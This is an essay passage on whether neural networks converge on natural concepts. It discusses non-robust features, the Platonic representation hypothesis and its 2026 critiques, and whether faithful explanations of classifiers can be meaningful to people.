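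Non-robust features look like a counterexample, but a defender can reasonably reply that the classifiers' training is too narrow. Whether an animal will chase a mouse doesn't depend on a faint texture in its photograph. A classifier trained only on small, still pictures with labels never has to predict the chase, so its training does little to favor the patterns that would help predict it. If this is right, networks with richer experience should rely less on non-robust features. So far, more pictures alone haven't been enough. CLIP and DINOv3 learned from enormous collections, and Gupta and colleagues could still make both of them treat a nearly blank image as an object the researchers had chosen. But neither model had to act in the world, so the reply hasn't been fairly tested.

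*Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that learners converge from the "redundant information hypothesis", a mathematical account of what they converge on. Roughly, a natural abstraction is information that many parts of a system carry, so you can lose some parts and still recover it. The pixel average meets that standard well. It still gives the right label about 99.8% of the time when half the pixels are missing, or when every pixel gets random noise as strong as its natural variation. Only a change that pushes every pixel in the right direction defeats it, and such changes rarely occur naturally. If real non-robust features are like this, redundancy alone won't exclude them from the natural abstractions.

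The word "subsets" allows another explanation, which is that networks and people may have learned different subsets of the natural summaries. The summaries could then still be natural, but the claim that they are would be much less interesting, because the hope was that machines would share our concepts. Wentworth proposes an instrument that would detect the natural summaries in any system, much as a thermometer detects temperature. It could in principle show whether the faint texture is one of them. *Natural Abstractions* criticises the programme's progress and methods, and the more direct tests of convergence have come from elsewhere.

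### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as networks get larger, their internal representations become more alike, even across image and text models. When a vision model represents two photographs as similar, a larger language model is more likely to represent their captions as similar too. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's ideal forms.

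This also suggests a reply to the argument from non-robust features. A pattern that helps with only one task becomes less useful as a network has to perform more tasks, so models should stop using such shortcuts as they grow more capable. Non-robust features are of little use across training methods, which fits that expectation.

In several 2026 papers, researchers questioned how much networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks describe each example with more numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so a high score by chance becomes more likely. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while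 two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that each picture went with the wrong caption, measured the similarity again, and repeated this many times. They took the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If two networks scored 0.6 out of 1 and shuffling gave a $\tau$ of 0.5, the corrected score would be only 0.2.

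They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the overall arrangement of all the examples. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each example's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Unrelated models share about 1%, however wide they are, and this measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which examples were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They say that the trend in overall arrangement "disappears", which is a bit strong for a drop from 0.86 to 0.45.

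Later papers dispute what the contrast means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) place the measures in a single ordering of criteria. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria models from separate training runs reliably meet. If so, some of what networks agree on reflects how they were trained, and the same is suspected of non-robust features.

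Two networks could agree completely about neighbours and still use different patterns. One might recognise cats by their ears and another by a faint texture. Both would put cats near other cats, so both would match a language model that groups captions about cats. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. Researchers compare networks on ordinary pictures, but non-robust features matter most on perturbed ones, so repeating the neighbour comparison on perturbed pictures would connect the two lines of research.

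*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar internal structures don't show that networks represent reality. Without a better account of what a representation is about, proponents of the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. The paper connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose some state of a network occurs for cats and also for perturbed dogs. We say that the state means "cat" and that the network is wrong about the dogs, but the state could instead mean "cat or perturbed dog", in which case the network is never wrong. Finding the same state in ten other networks doesn't settle which meaning is correct, because it occurs in them for the same dogs.

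Comparing models with brains is another possible check. If brains also approach the shared model, then better models should resemble them more, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues for language. For vision, Qian and colleagues' small comparison found that better models resembled monkeys less, which is some evidence against the idea that machine and animal vision converge.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

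An explanation of a classifier's answer is faithful if it reports what the classifier used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of a standard classifier's answer will mean little to people, because standard classifiers use non-robust features, which people can't make sense of. An explanation that means a lot to people will therefore leave out part of what the classifier used. Some methods produce tidier explanations by favouring results that look natural to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these methods hide features that contribute to the answer, and that the only solution is to build human preferences into the training.

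The weak step is the claim that people can't make sense of the features. The paper's abstract calls them "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a brittle feature can still be comprehensible. The pixel average is extremely brittle, yet the explanation "cat pictures are very slightly brighter" is faithful and easy to understand. People can't see the difference in any single pixel, but they can understand it, just as they can understand a thermal camera's pictures without seeing infrared light. If Springer and colleagues are right that many non-robust features are fragments of familiar things, it might be enough to enlarge the texture of a nose, for example, and label it. Ensembles would be much harder to explain this way.

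The noise-like maps that often illustrate the problem show only what a classifier is sensitive to, so they don't settle it. Engstrom and colleagues themselves distinguish sensitivity from reliance on a useful feature. Some of the sensitivity comes from bugs that don't contribute to correct answers. A faithful explanation of why a classifier recognised a cat in an ordinary image could leave those bugs out, and might be less noisy than the map.

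Buckner objects that understanding is only one of the things we want from an explanation. We also want it to be precise, accurate, stable when conditions change, and consistent with what else we know. Features we can't grasp intuitively might have all of these qualities, so we could accept some loss of understanding in exchange. That is reasonable for protein folding, where a chemist can check the predicted shape. It is less comforting for a doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged a scan, because non-robust features tend to be unstable.

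The warning about tidy explanations still holds despite these objections. If much of the standard classifiers' higher accuracy on Mouton and colleagues' medical images comes from non-robust features, an explanation that mentions only shapes and visible structures can't show why a standard classifier gets the extra images right. Switching to the robust classifier would make the explanations easier to read, but they would describe a different, less accurate classifier.
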